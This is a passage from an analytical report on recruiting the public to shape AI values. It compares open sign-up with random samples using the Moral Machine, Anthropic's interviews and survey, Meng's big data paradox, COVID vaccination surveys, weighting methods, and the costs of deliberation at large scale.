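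Anthropic told users it would publish its findings and use them to improve its models and services. It says the results inform how it builds Claude, and it planned a further study of Claude's effects on wellbeing over time. Unlike the panel that wrote a constitution in 2023, the interviewees produced no document to compare with the model's later behaviour.

### The Moral Machine

A simpler task attracted many more people. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad and colleagues (2018) used a website to gather 40 million decisions from millions of people in 233 countries and territories. In the site's main mode, visitors judged 13 dilemmas per session, each a choice between two outcomes, such as a car killing its passengers or killing pedestrians. The researchers varied who was in danger, using 20 types of character.

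Awad and colleagues had a statistical reason for opening the Moral Machine site to everyone. An ordinary survey can test whether people would rather save many lives than few, or the young rather than the old. But combining a dozen such preferences produces millions of possible scenarios, which they explain need more answers than conventional methods can collect. They also wanted to compare countries, which required even more answers.

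Visitors could also design their own dilemmas for others to discuss, but in the main mode they could only choose between the two outcomes on the screen. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that this two-choice format made people appear to want some lives treated as worth more than others.

Researchers, including some from the original team, soon used the answers to build a decision-making system. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) treats 1,303,778 visitors as voters. The method estimates how much weight each visitor gave to 23 features of a dilemma, such as the number of people in danger. It then combines these individual models into one summary model, which can choose between outcomes that no visitor saw.

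The data contained 18,254,285 comparisons, or 14 per voter. With so few comparisons for estimating 23 weights, each voter's model must be rough, and the system relies on errors cancelling out across voters. The researchers had tested the individual models on artificial data, but could not repeat that test on the real data because nobody knows which outcome the real preferences of 1.3 million people would select.

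*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises the step from collecting opinions to automating decisions. Awad had said the experiment's original purpose was purely descriptive, yet he and two of its co-authors also worked on the proposal for a voting system. A designer can average people's answers to learn what they would choose, but the average can't settle whether that choice is right.

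Researchers still use the data. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each country as one voter, with weights estimated from its visitors' answers. It excludes countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and those whose models predicted badly, which leaves 137. A country that barely qualified has as much influence as one with a million answers. Giving countries equal votes prevents those with the most visitors from deciding the result, but it can't correct an imbalance within a country. If most of the site's visitors from Brazil were young men, Brazil's vote mostly reflects their views.

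Even a very large open process can yield small samples once researchers divide the participants into groups. From June 2017 the site also offered three classic dilemmas about runaway railway wagons. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* reports on the 70,000 participants who answered all three in the first 20 months. Only 42 countries had the minimum of 200 such participants that the researchers required.

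### Consultations that accept proposals

Open civic consultations usually let participants put proposals to each other, as vTaiwan's do through Polis. Recursive Public, a pilot vTaiwan helped run, also let people who were not customers of any AI company say what the priorities for governing AI should be.

vTaiwan's discussions of AI regulation were also open to people who had not voted online. This suited those who preferred to talk, though attending a meeting has its own requirements, such as having the evening free.

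Governments have also used open consultations internationally. Before the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the French civic platform Make.org hosted an online consultation where members of the public could submit short proposals and vote on other people's. The results were advice to the summit and did not bind the governments attending.

### What openness can bring in

An open invitation can reach people who are not on any survey panel. Participants in Meta's forums had to understand each other in small groups, which limits the number of languages. Anthropic's interviewees each talked to Claude alone, so one person was enough to add a language. The interviewees included a soldier in Ukraine who turned to AI for comfort during the fighting and a Ukrainian office worker who was unable to speak and had built a text-to-speech tool with Claude.

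Open sign-up can also bring in enough people to show unusual uses of AI. Among the 13.7% whose main hope was personal growth or wellbeing, about 5% wanted a romantic connection with an AI. That is roughly 550 people, while a sample of 1,000 of the same users would include about seven. A developer writing rules for romantic conversations could learn much more from the 550, even without knowing how common such wishes are among the public.

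Open sign-up also lets people volunteer because they have relevant experience. Nearly half of the lawyers in Anthropic's interviews mentioned encountering unreliable AI firsthand. Educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average interviewee to report having seen people's thinking skills decline, presumably their students'. A teacher may have watched a hundred students use a chatbot, so her account can add information that another vote in a poll wouldn't.

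A teacher who has just caught half a class cheating has more reason to volunteer to be interviewed than a colleague whose students use AI sensibly. The interviews support the claim that teachers see this problem, but they are much weaker evidence of how common it is among students.

Open sign-up also lets people take part without anyone's permission. Someone who failed the screening questions for Collective Constitutional AI could not contest her exclusion by arguing that the rules affected her too. An open process lets her decide for herself whether they do, which matters to those who think people have a moral claim to take part in decisions that affect them. This works only if the other entry conditions don't exclude her, and requiring an account with an AI company may well exclude her.

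### Who volunteers

The Moral Machine has the clearest figures on its participants. Its published analysis covers 2.3 million users, of whom 586,000 gave demographic information. Only 27% of these were women, and 2% chose neither male nor female. Most of the 463,675 survey respondents used in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) were under 30. Their education levels varied widely, and many placed themselves in the middle of the political scale.

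About three-quarters of the users in the analysis provided no demographic information, so this profile covers only the volunteers who chose to provide it. The rest may have been older, younger, or more often female.

The best information about who took part in Anthropic's interviews is geographical. About 23,000 interviewees were in North America, 15,000 in Western Europe and 9,000 in Southern and Eastern Europe, which together make up nearly 60% of the total. About 10,000 were in East Asia and 8,000 in Latin America and the Caribbean. South Asia, where about a quarter of the world's people live, had 5,000, and Sub-Saharan Africa had 2,000. Global percentages from these interviews therefore mostly reflect the answers of North Americans and Europeans. This affects the results, because 18% of interviewees in Sub-Saharan Africa had no concerns about AI, compared with 8% in North America.

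The information about interviewees' work is less certain, because Anthropic had Claude infer occupations from what people happened to mention. Claude could infer a career stage for only about half of them. Those in management occupations were mostly entrepreneurs using Claude to build a business. In a survey of the whole workforce, the same category would include many salaried managers, whose experience of AI may be quite different.

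Missing demographic details limit what an organiser can correct afterwards. Raking, the weighting method that Meta's forum used, needs each participant's age, gender or education. The Moral Machine could apply it only to the quarter of users who gave such information. Raking could make the women in that group count for half of the result, but it would still include only women who had chosen to visit a website about car crashes.

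## How self-selection changes the answers

More visitors would not have made the Moral Machine's sample more representative. If a website about car crashes appeals mainly to young men, a sample ten times as large will still be mostly young men. The result will look more precise because the margin of error shrinks as a sample grows, but the margin of error covers only chance variation from random sampling, not errors that come from who decides to take part.

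### Why a larger sample doesn't cure it

The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula that covers both kinds of error:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

The error is the average answer in the sample minus the average in the whole population. N is the number of people in the population, and n is the number who take part. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much people's answers differ. For a yes-or-no question it is largest, at 0.5, when the population is evenly split. The last term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between taking part and the answer. It is positive if people who would say yes are more likely to take part, and zero if taking part is unrelated to the answer.

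The formula is exact for any sample, because it only rearranges the definition of an average. It applies whether people are chosen by lottery or sign up on a public website, provided that they answer truthfully.

Suppose a country has 250 million adults, and 80,000 of them, about as many as took Anthropic's interview, say whether a chatbot should give its own opinions on politics. The country is evenly split, and the correlation is 0.005. Then:

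√((250,000,000 − 80,000)/80,000) = √3,124 ≈ 55.9

error = 0.005 × 55.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.14

The process reports 64% support when the true figure is 50%. The usual margin of error for 80,000 answers is about 0.35 percentage points, a fortieth of the actual error. Meng also works out an effective sample size, which is the size of the random sample that would typically be just as far off:

effective size ≈ 1/(ρ² × (N − n)/n) = 1/(0.000025 × 3,124) ≈ 13

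For estimating this one percentage, the 80,000 volunteers are worth about 13 people drawn by lottery.

With so few people taking part, even a correlation of 0.005 matters. At that level, about 41 in every 100,000 supporters join, compared with 23 in every 100,000 opponents, so supporters are nearly 1.8 times as likely to join. That could easily happen if supporters are keener on chatbots. In a country this large, a random draw of any size would typically produce a correlation of about 0.00006.

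The correlation of 0.005 in this example is an assumption. Nobody can calculate the true value from the answers alone, because they come only from people who took part. Calculating it also requires an outside source, such as an election result.

A correlation from one sample can't be applied to another of very different size. With 1,000 participants, a correlation of 0.005 would give an impossible error of 125 percentage points, because the highest correlation a sample of that size could have in this country is about 0.002. It makes more sense to hold constant supporters' relative likelihood of joining. If they are always 1.8 times as likely to join, the result is 64% support whether 1,000 people take part or 800,000, but the usual margin of error falls from 3.1 points to 0.1. Meng calls this the big data paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong result.

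A larger sample does help if the extra people differ from the earlier ones, for example because the organiser started advertising where opponents of chatbots will see it. It also helps if it includes nearly everyone. If 900 of a company's 1,000 employees answer a question and half say yes, the true share must lie between 45% and 55%, whatever the other 100 think. In the example above, 99.97% of the population stayed away, so the same reasoning puts almost no limit on the true share.

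Meng studied the 2016 US presidential election because the vote count later showed how people had voted. He used the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey that drew most of its respondents from YouGov's opt-in panel, and compared the answers of 35,829 confirmed voters with the result in each state. The average correlation between voting for Donald Trump and being in the sample was about −0.005, so Trump voters were less likely to be in it. These respondents were about 0.03% of all voters, close to the share in the example, so the correlation assumed there is at least plausible in size. But Meng's figure comes from a closed sample, before weighting, and the correlation for a question about chatbots could be much larger or smaller.

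The same survey was much more accurate for Hillary Clinton, Trump's opponent. The correlations for voting for her centred on zero, and the usual 95% intervals contained her actual share in 26 of the 50 states and Washington, DC, but Trump's in only three. The accuracy for the two candidates can differ because respondents could also be undecided or prefer someone else. The same group of respondents can therefore give a misleading result on one question and a nearly correct one on another.

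### Two large surveys that got vaccination wrong

Some vaccination surveys, like election polls, could later be checked against an official count. In early 2021, several surveys asked Americans whether they had had a COVID-19 vaccine while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, was counting the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these surveys with the CDC's count.

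| Survey | Who could answer | Responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Facebook users who saw an advertisement for it | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | People in randomly selected households for which the Census Bureau had a phone number or email address | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | Members of a panel that Ipsos recruits by post from random addresses | 1,000 per survey | 4 points |

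By the end of May, the Facebook survey estimated that 70% of adults were vaccinated, while the CDC's figure was 53% (Harvard, 2021). Bradley and colleagues calculate that the survey's 250,000 weekly responses in April had an effective sample size of less than 10. The small Axios–Ipsos survey was far more accurate, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 surveys.

None of the three was open to everyone, and all of them used random selection at some stage. *Leveraging 13 million responses to the U.S. COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey* describes how Facebook showed the advertisement to a random sample of its adult users each day. The random selection ended there, because each person then decided whether to click through to the questionnaire. Anthropic's interview invitation worked similarly.

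Bradley and colleagues also found problems in how the two large surveys tracked trends and compared places. Organisers of large surveys sometimes say their data are better for these purposes than for estimating a single percentage. Both surveys made vaccination appear to rise faster than it did. In March, their rankings of the states by vaccination rate agreed only weakly with the CDC's, although the agreement was much better by May.

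Self-selection may not explain all of the error, since some people may have said they were vaccinated when they weren't. The official count was also imperfect, but even if it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by at least 14 points.

A second example comes from India. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compares the global version of the Facebook survey, which had a median of 25,000 responses, with a survey by the polling firm CVoter, which had a median of 2,700. Both overestimated vaccination in mid-2021, and the larger survey was further off.

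A small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the CDC's figure. The Axios–Ipsos survey did well because of how Ipsos recruited its panel. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to members who had neither. In the researchers' comparison, these members made up only 21 of the 995 respondents to one survey. Leaving them out would have raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point, moving it further from the true rate.

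### How AI users differ from other people

There is no official count of how many people want a chatbot to refuse a request, so nobody can calculate the error in an open sign-up process about AI values. A survey that includes people who don't use AI can at least show how much their answers differ from those of people who do.

For the Anthropic Public Record, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 American members of YouGov's panel in November and December 2025. Respondents rated how much each of 20 possible harms from AI worried them.

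Job loss was the most common fear. It worried 64% of people overall, 54% of those who used AI at work every day, and 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. Fear of becoming unable to think without AI showed the same 16-point gap, at 46% among daily users at work and 62% among those who never used AI at work. An open process that reached only daily workplace users would therefore underestimate the public's worry about job loss by about 10 points, even if all of them took part.

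Heavy use made much less difference to views on regulation. Anthropic surveyed 2,717 people who used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives, a group that makes up about 6% of Americans. Of these respondents, 74% thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of everyone. Their views on eight areas, such as privacy and child safety, were also nearly the same as the public's. But they were less worried about every harm on the list, trusted AI companies more, and were much less likely to say that AI development should slow down or stop.

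How much self-selection distorts the answers therefore depends on the question, as it did with Trump and Clinton. Heavy users could represent the public fairly well on whether governments should regulate AI, but badly on whether companies should slow down. An organiser can't tell whether a group's answers to a particular question match the public's without also surveying people outside the group.

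These comparisons capture only part of self-selection, because they show how users differ from non-users within a panel of people who like answering surveys. Claude users who accept an invitation to a 10-minute interview may also differ from those who close the pop-up, and the Public Record has no information about whether they do.

It is tempting to measure the effect of self-selection by comparing the survey with Anthropic's open interviews from the same winter. The three most common concerns in each were:

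| | Public Record | Open interviews |
|---|---|---|
| First | Job loss, 64% | Unreliable answers, 26.7% |
| Second | Being unable to think without AI, 56% | Jobs and the economy, 22.3% |
| Third | Misinformation, 52% | Loss of human autonomy, 21.9% |

The two exercises differed in several ways besides who took part, so the gap in the table may not mean that the public is nearly three times as worried about jobs as Claude users are.

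The survey covered one country, while the interviews covered 159. This difference matters little for jobs, because the figure for the roughly 23,000 interviewees in North America was 24.6%, only slightly higher than for all interviewees.

The format of the question matters much more. The survey asked about job loss, and Anthropic counted every respondent who was at least "somewhat worried" about it. Interviewees counted only if they raised it unprompted.

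The measures also differed, because survey respondents rated their own worry while Claude coded the interviews. Claude's job category also included inequality and stagnant wages, which should have made the interview figure higher.

Most of the gap between 64% and 22% probably comes from how Anthropic asked the question and coded the answers, and little of it from who answered. Among daily workplace users in the United States, who chose from a list, 54% were worried about job loss, only 10 points below the American public as a whole. Among North American Claude users, who answered an open question, about 25% raised jobs or the economy. The comparison is rough because the two groups are not identical, but both use AI, and their figures are still about 29 points apart.

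The order of the concerns may show the effect of self-selection more clearly. Unreliability came first in the interviews but was not among the five most common fears in the survey. People have to use a chatbot to experience its unreliability, so a group made up entirely of users should mention it more often. But the survey's fixed list may also have affected the result, since respondents could only rate the harms Anthropic had put on it.

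### What weighting can and can't repair

Researchers usually correct an unbalanced sample by weighting the answers afterwards, as Meta's forum did by raking. Each participant's answer counts in proportion to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

Weighting works if, within each group, the people who took part think like those who didn't. It can correct only for traits that the organiser has measured and whose share in the population is known.

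Suppose half of a country's population is under 45 and half of its adults use AI. At every age, 70% of users and 30% of non-users support a proposed rule, so overall support is 50%. An AI company runs an open consultation in which 80% of participants are under 45. Users make up 90% of these younger participants and 80% of the older ones.

| | Estimated support |
|---|---|
| Whole population | 50% |
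| Participants, unweighted | 65% |
| Participants, weighted by age | 64% |
| Participants, weighted by AI use | 50% |

Weighting by age gives the consultation the right age profile but removes only about one point of the 15-point error. The error arose because AI users were overrepresented, and older participants were nearly as likely to be users as younger ones. Weighting by AI use removes the whole error, but only because support in this example depends on nothing else and some non-users took part. If participants needed an account with the company, there might be no non-users to give extra weight to.

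The Census survey on vaccination ran into this limit. People with no more than a high school education made up 14% of its respondents in March 2021 but 39% of US adults. Bradley and colleagues report that weighting raised their share to 39%, and the survey also weighted by race. It still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points in May. The less educated people who answered were presumably more likely to be vaccinated than those who didn't answer. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political party and living in a rural area may explain some of the difference, but the survey did not weight by either.

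The Facebook survey did not weight by education, so people with no more than a high school education made up only 21% of its weighted sample. To test how much the weights mattered, Bradley and colleagues took one week of Axios–Ipsos data from March and weighted it only by age and gender, a simplified version of Facebook's method. This made the estimate one point worse, leaving it 2 points too high. Facebook's estimate for the same period was 11 points too high, so recruitment evidently accounted for much more of the difference than weighting did.

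Weighting by the wrong trait can make an estimate worse. In the Public Record, the heaviest AI users were disproportionately college-educated and less worried than the public about job loss. But across the public as a whole, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about it than those with a high school education or less. Suppose an organiser weights a sample of heavy users to match the census on education, which gives graduates less weight. If graduates are also more worried among heavy users, the estimate, already below the public's 64%, falls further.

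Uneven weights also make an estimate less precise. In the example above, non-users are 12% of the participants but have to count as 50%, so each of their answers weighs about seven times as much as a user's. A thousand participants weighted this way give an estimate about as precise as 420 with equal weights, and a few unusual non-users can noticeably change the result. Meng shows that weighting reduces the total error only if it lowers the correlation between taking part and the answer by enough to make up for the lost precision.

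The best traits to weight by are those closely connected to the answer. Since June 2021, according to Bradley and colleagues, the polling organisation AP–NORC has weighted its COVID-19 surveys to match the official vaccination rate. This makes the vaccination figure correct and may improve the answers to related questions. The organiser of an open process on AI could similarly ask participants how often they use AI, then weight their answers to match the rates of AI use found in a good random survey of the population. But the organiser may have hoped to avoid running a random survey by using open sign-up.

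### Training a model on a more balanced group

A developer needs to know whether an unbalanced group of people changes the resulting chatbot as well as the percentages. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested this in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* using PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated models' answers and gave their demographic details. The researchers used the ratings to train several copies of a small open model, Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters.

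The first copy learned from all 1,394 raters. The second learned only from a panel of 145, which Sana and colleagues selected from the 1,394 using leximin, the lottery method used for citizens' assemblies. The panel had to match US adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status, within set tolerances. The third learned from everyone, but the researchers weighted each rater by their chance of being selected for such a panel. Raters from groups scarce in the pool were more likely to be selected, so their ratings counted for more.

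Sana and colleagues then compared the models with the constitution that the public panel wrote for Collective Constitutional AI. They count 75 clauses in it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the models' answers by how well they followed that clause. It ranked the answers to each of the 3,000 questions five times, with the answers in a different random order each time.

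| Comparison | Share of comparisons won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of 145 against full pool | 0.618 | 0.602 to 0.634 |
| Reweighted pool against full pool | 0.520 | 0.506 to 0.534 |

A model with no advantage would win half the time, so the panel's model did clearly better than the full pool's, and the reweighted model did only slightly better than the full pool's. The order was the same for two smaller Llama models. Sana and colleagues conclude that choosing a representative group of raters can bring a model closer to the values of a representative public.

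The reweighted result is probably the better measure of how much demographic balance contributes. Sana and colleagues prove that the reweighted training objective equals the average of the objectives for all the panels the lottery might have drawn. If balance alone explained the panel's success, the reweighted model should have done about as well as a typical panel's model. It won 52% of comparisons, compared with 62% for the panel's model, so much of the panel's advantage may have another cause.

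The panel's result may be luck, because the researchers drew only one panel. The narrow intervals in the table reflect uncertainty about the questions and rankings, and don't show how much the result would change with another 145 people. The training could also explain the result. Every model received the same number of training steps, so the panel's model went through its much smaller set of ratings about 20 times, while the full pool's model went through its set twice. Sana and colleagues checked this by retraining the panel's model for fewer steps, and it still came first, by a slightly smaller margin. They did not train a model on 145 raters chosen without quotas, which would have separated the effect of balance from the effect of a small group.

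Some of the reweighted model's small two-point advantage may come from giving every rater equal influence before applying the weights, rather than from the weights themselves. In the full pool's model, people who supplied more comparisons had more influence.

Judging the models against this constitution also favoured the panel somewhat, because another closed group, selected with US quotas to resemble Americans, had written it. That group's members had also passed a screening for interest in AI. An open consultation might have written different rules, and the full pool's model might have followed those better.

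The judge, GPT-5.2, was also a model. Its five rankings of each set of answers usually agreed, but that shows only that it was consistent. People might have read the clauses differently, and Sana and colleagues acknowledge the need for human judges.

The panel also may not have represented Americans well, since only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States and 27 were in the United Kingdom. Its proportions of married people and graduates roughly matched those of the United States, but married graduates in Britain may not share the views of those in America. The researchers also trained a model on PRISM's own subset of 230 raters, which the dataset's creators had chosen to represent the United States. The panel's model beat this model in 57.6% of comparisons, which is hard to explain if the gain came from representing Americans more faithfully.

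Finally, researchers had recruited the full pool of paid raters for a study. None had joined through an open call, so the experiment compares two ways of using a closed sample. Volunteers from an open process might be less balanced than PRISM's raters, and selecting a panel from them could then make a bigger difference.

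## What more participants add, and what they cost

A larger group gives more precise estimates, is more likely to include members of small minorities, and may come up with ideas that a smaller one would miss. But recruiting more people doesn't correct for who chooses to join, and the organiser has more people to find and more answers to read.

### Precision

Increasing a random sample from 1,000 people to 80,000 cuts the margin of error from about 3.1 percentage points to 0.35. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, so each extra thousand soon adds very little precision. Few decisions about a chatbot would depend on whether 61% or 62% of the public supports a rule.

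Large samples are more useful for comparing parts of the population. For example, the 2,717 heaviest AI users in Anthropic's Public Record would have a margin of error of just under 2 points if they were a random sample. A survey of 1,000 would have included only about 50 of them. The margin would have been about 14 points, and researchers could have learned almost nothing about how these users differ from everyone else.

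### Small groups

If a group makes up a share p of the population, the chance that a random sample of n people includes at least one member is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a group that makes up 0.1% of the population, this gives:

| People drawn at random | Chance of at least one member | Expected number of members |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 80,000 | Almost 100% | 80 |

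A single member can raise an objection but can't show how many of the others share it. Even with 80 members, the margin of error is 11 points. Reducing it to about 5 points would take 400 members, and an organiser would have to survey 400,000 people to reach that number.

Recruiting those 400 directly is far cheaper. In this method, called oversampling, the organiser takes more people from a small group than its share of the population, then gives each of them less weight in the overall result. Anthropic did this with states, aiming for about 1,000 respondents in most and about 500 in a few small ones, such as Wyoming. A proportional sample of the same total size would have included only about 90 people from Wyoming. Even so, the margin of error was 2.6 points in California, New York and Texas but 9.1 in Wyoming, and Anthropic found only 232 respondents in Alaska, presumably because few Alaskans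 belong to the panel.

Oversampling works only for groups that the organiser has thought of and can identify. YouGov knows which state its members live in, but it probably doesn't have a list of people who talk to a chatbot about a parent's death. Anthropic heard from one such person in its open interviews. However, the formula assumes that members of the group are as likely to take part as anyone else, so it doesn't apply to open sign-up.

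### New ideas

The same formula applies to ideas. A random group of 1,000 has a 95% chance of including someone who would suggest a given idea if 3 people in 1,000 would suggest it. With 80,000 people, the same is true of an idea that only one person in about 27,000 would suggest. Some of these rarer ideas may be valuable, such as a risk that only a specialist would notice, but many will be merely unusual. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked 1,000 Americans how AI was changing their lives and used software to pick out the most distinctive answers, one of which came from someone who used AI to help brew kombucha.

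There is little evidence on how quickly new ideas run out. Moderators kept only about a quarter of the statements submitted for Collective Constitutional AI, partly because some repeated others. *A System for Interleaving Discussion and Summarization in Online Collaboration* (2020) cites earlier research in which large groups produced many shallow and redundant ideas and struggled to choose among them. In that research, people who saw repetitive ideas tended to borrow from them, while good examples led to more varied ideas. What participants see before they write may therefore matter, as well as the number of participants.

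Neither source counts the new ideas that each additional thousand people bring. An organiser could do this by reading statements in order of arrival and plotting the running total of distinct ideas. If the curve flattened after a few hundred people, recruiting thousands more to write statements would be hard to justify.

### Reading and voting on 90,000 statements

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI submitted about 1.1 statements each. At that rate, 80,000 people would submit about 90,000 statements. A moderator who spent one minute reviewing each would need 1,500 hours, or most of a working year.

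Moderation involves editing statements as well as deleting bad ones. Where possible, Huang and colleagues rewrote unclear statements, changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users." Later, two people independently split the statements into separate ideas, and three people independently merged those that overlapped. The number of possible overlaps grows much faster than the number of statements, from about 38,000 pairs among 275 statements to about 242 million among 22,000. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) quotes Colin Megill, the founder of Polis, acknowledging that its conversations take a lot of labour to moderate well.

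Voting also becomes harder to organise. The table assumes that 80,000 participants would write and vote at the same rate as the original 1,002, and that moderators would keep the same share of statements. Moderators would probably keep a smaller share, because later statements are more likely to repeat earlier ones.

| | 1,002 participants | 80,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Statements submitted | 1,127 | 90,000 |
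| Statements after moderation | 275 | 22,000 |
| Votes | 38,252 | 3.1 million |
| Average votes per statement | 139 | 139 |
| Share of statements each person votes on | 14% | 0.17% |

Eighty times as many participants would not make the vote on each statement more precise, because they would add new statements as well as votes. More votes per statement would have been useful even in the original exercise. Huang and colleagues found two opinion groups, and the smaller had about a third of the participants, so a typical statement received only about 50 votes from it. By a rough calculation, this makes the group-aware consensus score of a statement near the 0.723 cut-off uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were probably close enough to the cut-off for chance to affect whether they entered the constitution.

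With 22,000 statements, it would also be much harder to tell which participants think alike. If the software showed statements at random, two participants in the original exercise would have voted on about five of the same ones. In the larger exercise, only about one pair in 15 would have any in common. Polis would have to fill 99.8% of the table of votes with averages. Grossi (2026) notes in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that this method may be considered crude, and he sees a democratic problem in assigning people opinions they never expressed. Remesh, the platform used for *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, uses a small number of ratings to estimate each participant's agreement with every response. Its estimates may be better, but the democratic objection still applies.

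The organiser can make better use of the votes by directing more of them to the most promising statements, as Polis's weighting is meant to do. If each of the 22,000 statements first gets 30 votes, that uses 660,000 votes and leaves 2.4 million, enough to give the 500 most promising statements about 4,800 more each. But with 30 votes the margin of error is about 18 points, so some good statements would drop out by chance. Ideas that matter a lot to a small group would usually drop out too.

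Grossi describes two ways to protect such groups when choosing a shortlist. One is to choose statements so that as many participants as possible approve of at least one. The other is to give each group of like-minded participants a share of the shortlist roughly in proportion to its size. Both depend on estimates from incomplete votes, so they work less well when each person has seen very few statements.

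A simpler solution is to let the first thousand people write statements and have everyone after them only vote. This keeps the list short and gives each statement far more votes, but people who join late can't add statements of their own.

### Automated interviews and summaries

An organiser with an automated interviewer like Anthropic's can hold more conversations without hiring more staff. But a person or program still has to condense the answers, and this can lose the unusual opinions that a large group was supposed to bring in.

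*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* measured such losses using 300 written opinions on each of ten questions. Eighteen language models summarised between 10 and 300 opinions at a time. Another model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, scored the results on several qualities, including how well they captured each opinion. Scores rose until the summariser had about 100 opinions and then levelled off, even though the other 200 may have contained new ideas.

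The researchers then collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Summaries captured these self-described minority opinions less well than the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for a question about tariffs and about 0.02 for one about AI. When the researchers instead used software to find unusual opinions, the gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Groups picked at random showed a gap of at most 0.002, so group size probably doesn't explain the difference. The exact size of the gap is less certain, because the scoring model's ratings correlated at only about 0.48 with people's own.

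*When Models Disagree* (2026) examines 1,260 public comments on a US proposal about what shops must stock to accept food assistance benefits. It argues that the usual tests can't show whether a model's interpretation is faithful to what people wrote, and recommends measuring where models disagree. This could direct human readers to the comments that models interpret differently, but would miss any mistake that all the models make.

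Checking automated answers by hand brings back some of the work that automation removed. The AI company Imbue had GPT-4 answer 15 questions about each public comment sent to the NTIA, a US government agency. Imbue compared GPT-4's answers with its own for 18 submissions, a number it chose partly to limit the cost, and also recruited 406 people to answer questions about the comments. Eighteen submissions are too few to measure accuracy precisely. If GPT-4 answered one question correctly for 17 of the 18, its accuracy on that question across all the comments could be from about 73% to nearly 100%, even if the 18 were selected at random.

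### Repeated rounds

An organiser can survey smaller groups several times instead of surveying a very large group once. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* recruit people through Prolific, a company that supplies research participants, for sessions of 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh. Prolific says the dialogues involve 1,000 people from over 70 countries every two months. The project's *Democracy and AI* reports six rounds and over 10,000 participants in 2025. Six rounds of 1,000 would total only 6,000, so either some rounds were larger or the total includes other exercises.

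Repeated rounds let the organiser ask about new subjects as they arise. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes one round that the project developed with the companies in the Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum to find out how far people would trust AI agents. However, 1,000 people from 70 countries averages only 14 per country, far too few for national results.

Repeated rounds can also show whether opinions are changing. If the organiser draws n people at random in each round, the margin of error for the change on an evenly split question is:

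margin = 1.96 × √((1 − r)/(2n))

Here r is the correlation between a person's answers in the two rounds. If each round has 1,000 different people, r is zero and the margin is 4.4 points. If the same 1,000 people return and r is 0.7, the margin falls to 2.4 points. Getting that precision from separate samples would take about 3,300 people per round.

The Collective Intelligence Project planned to introduce panels of returning participants in 2026. But some people drop out of such panels, and those who stay may pay more attention to AI because they are repeatedly asked about it.

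### What organisers pay

Most of the available cost figures are for citizens' assemblies. Involve's *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* gives a range of £150,000 to £750,000, depending on factors such as the group's size and how long it deliberates. For an assembly of 100 people, that would be £1,500 to £7,500 per participant. DemocracyNext, which publishes a guide to running assemblies, puts the cost of a small local one at about $26,000.

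Much of an assembly's budget pays for participants' time. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, found that deliberative processes lasted 3.7 full days on average, spread over 6.6 weeks. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* reports that an assembly in Boulder, Colorado, paid each participant $1,000, and lists childcare, translation and transport among the largest costs. If the goal is precision, an assembly of 100 is a poor use of money, because even a perfectly random group of that size has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points. But its members get time to learn and discuss, which a short survey can't offer.

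Costs for the AI exercises are harder to find. Neither Meta nor Stanford seems to have published a budget for the Community Forums. Anthropic gives no cost for the Public Record, and the Collective Intelligence Project gives none for its Global Dialogues. The prices that PureSpectrum and YouGov charged per respondent don't seem to be public either.

Huang and colleagues paid the people who compared their finished models at least $15.50 an hour. As a rough guide, paying participants that rate for a 15-minute session would cost about $3,900 for 1,000 people and $310,000 for 80,000, before any recruitment fees.

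Open processes can avoid much of this cost by relying on unpaid volunteers. No full budget for an open process on AI values seems to be public, so it is impossible to say how much of the cost is fixed and how much each participant adds. Anthropic could invite people through its own product and interview them with its own model, which most organisers can't do. A charity would have to pay for outreach, and probably for the model too.

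Translation costs rise sharply if participants read each other's statements, which Anthropic's interviewees didn't. If people using 70 languages voted on each other's 22,000 statements, the organiser would need about 1.5 million translations. Grossi considers automatic translation a potentially very useful application of language models, but no human team could check that many translations. Identity checks, which make it harder for one person to join many times, add a cost for each account. With 80,000 participants, every dollar per check would add $80,000.

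## Manipulation by outsiders, participants and organisers

Identity checks are worthwhile only if somebody would otherwise cheat. If joining a process is free and takes no effort, one actor can easily join a hundred times under different false identities, which is called a Sybil attack. Brigading is when somebody coordinates real people to swing the result.

A closed sample keeps out most outsiders who would try to manipulate the process. But its members can lie about themselves or have software answer for them, and the organiser can distort both closed samples and open sign-up.

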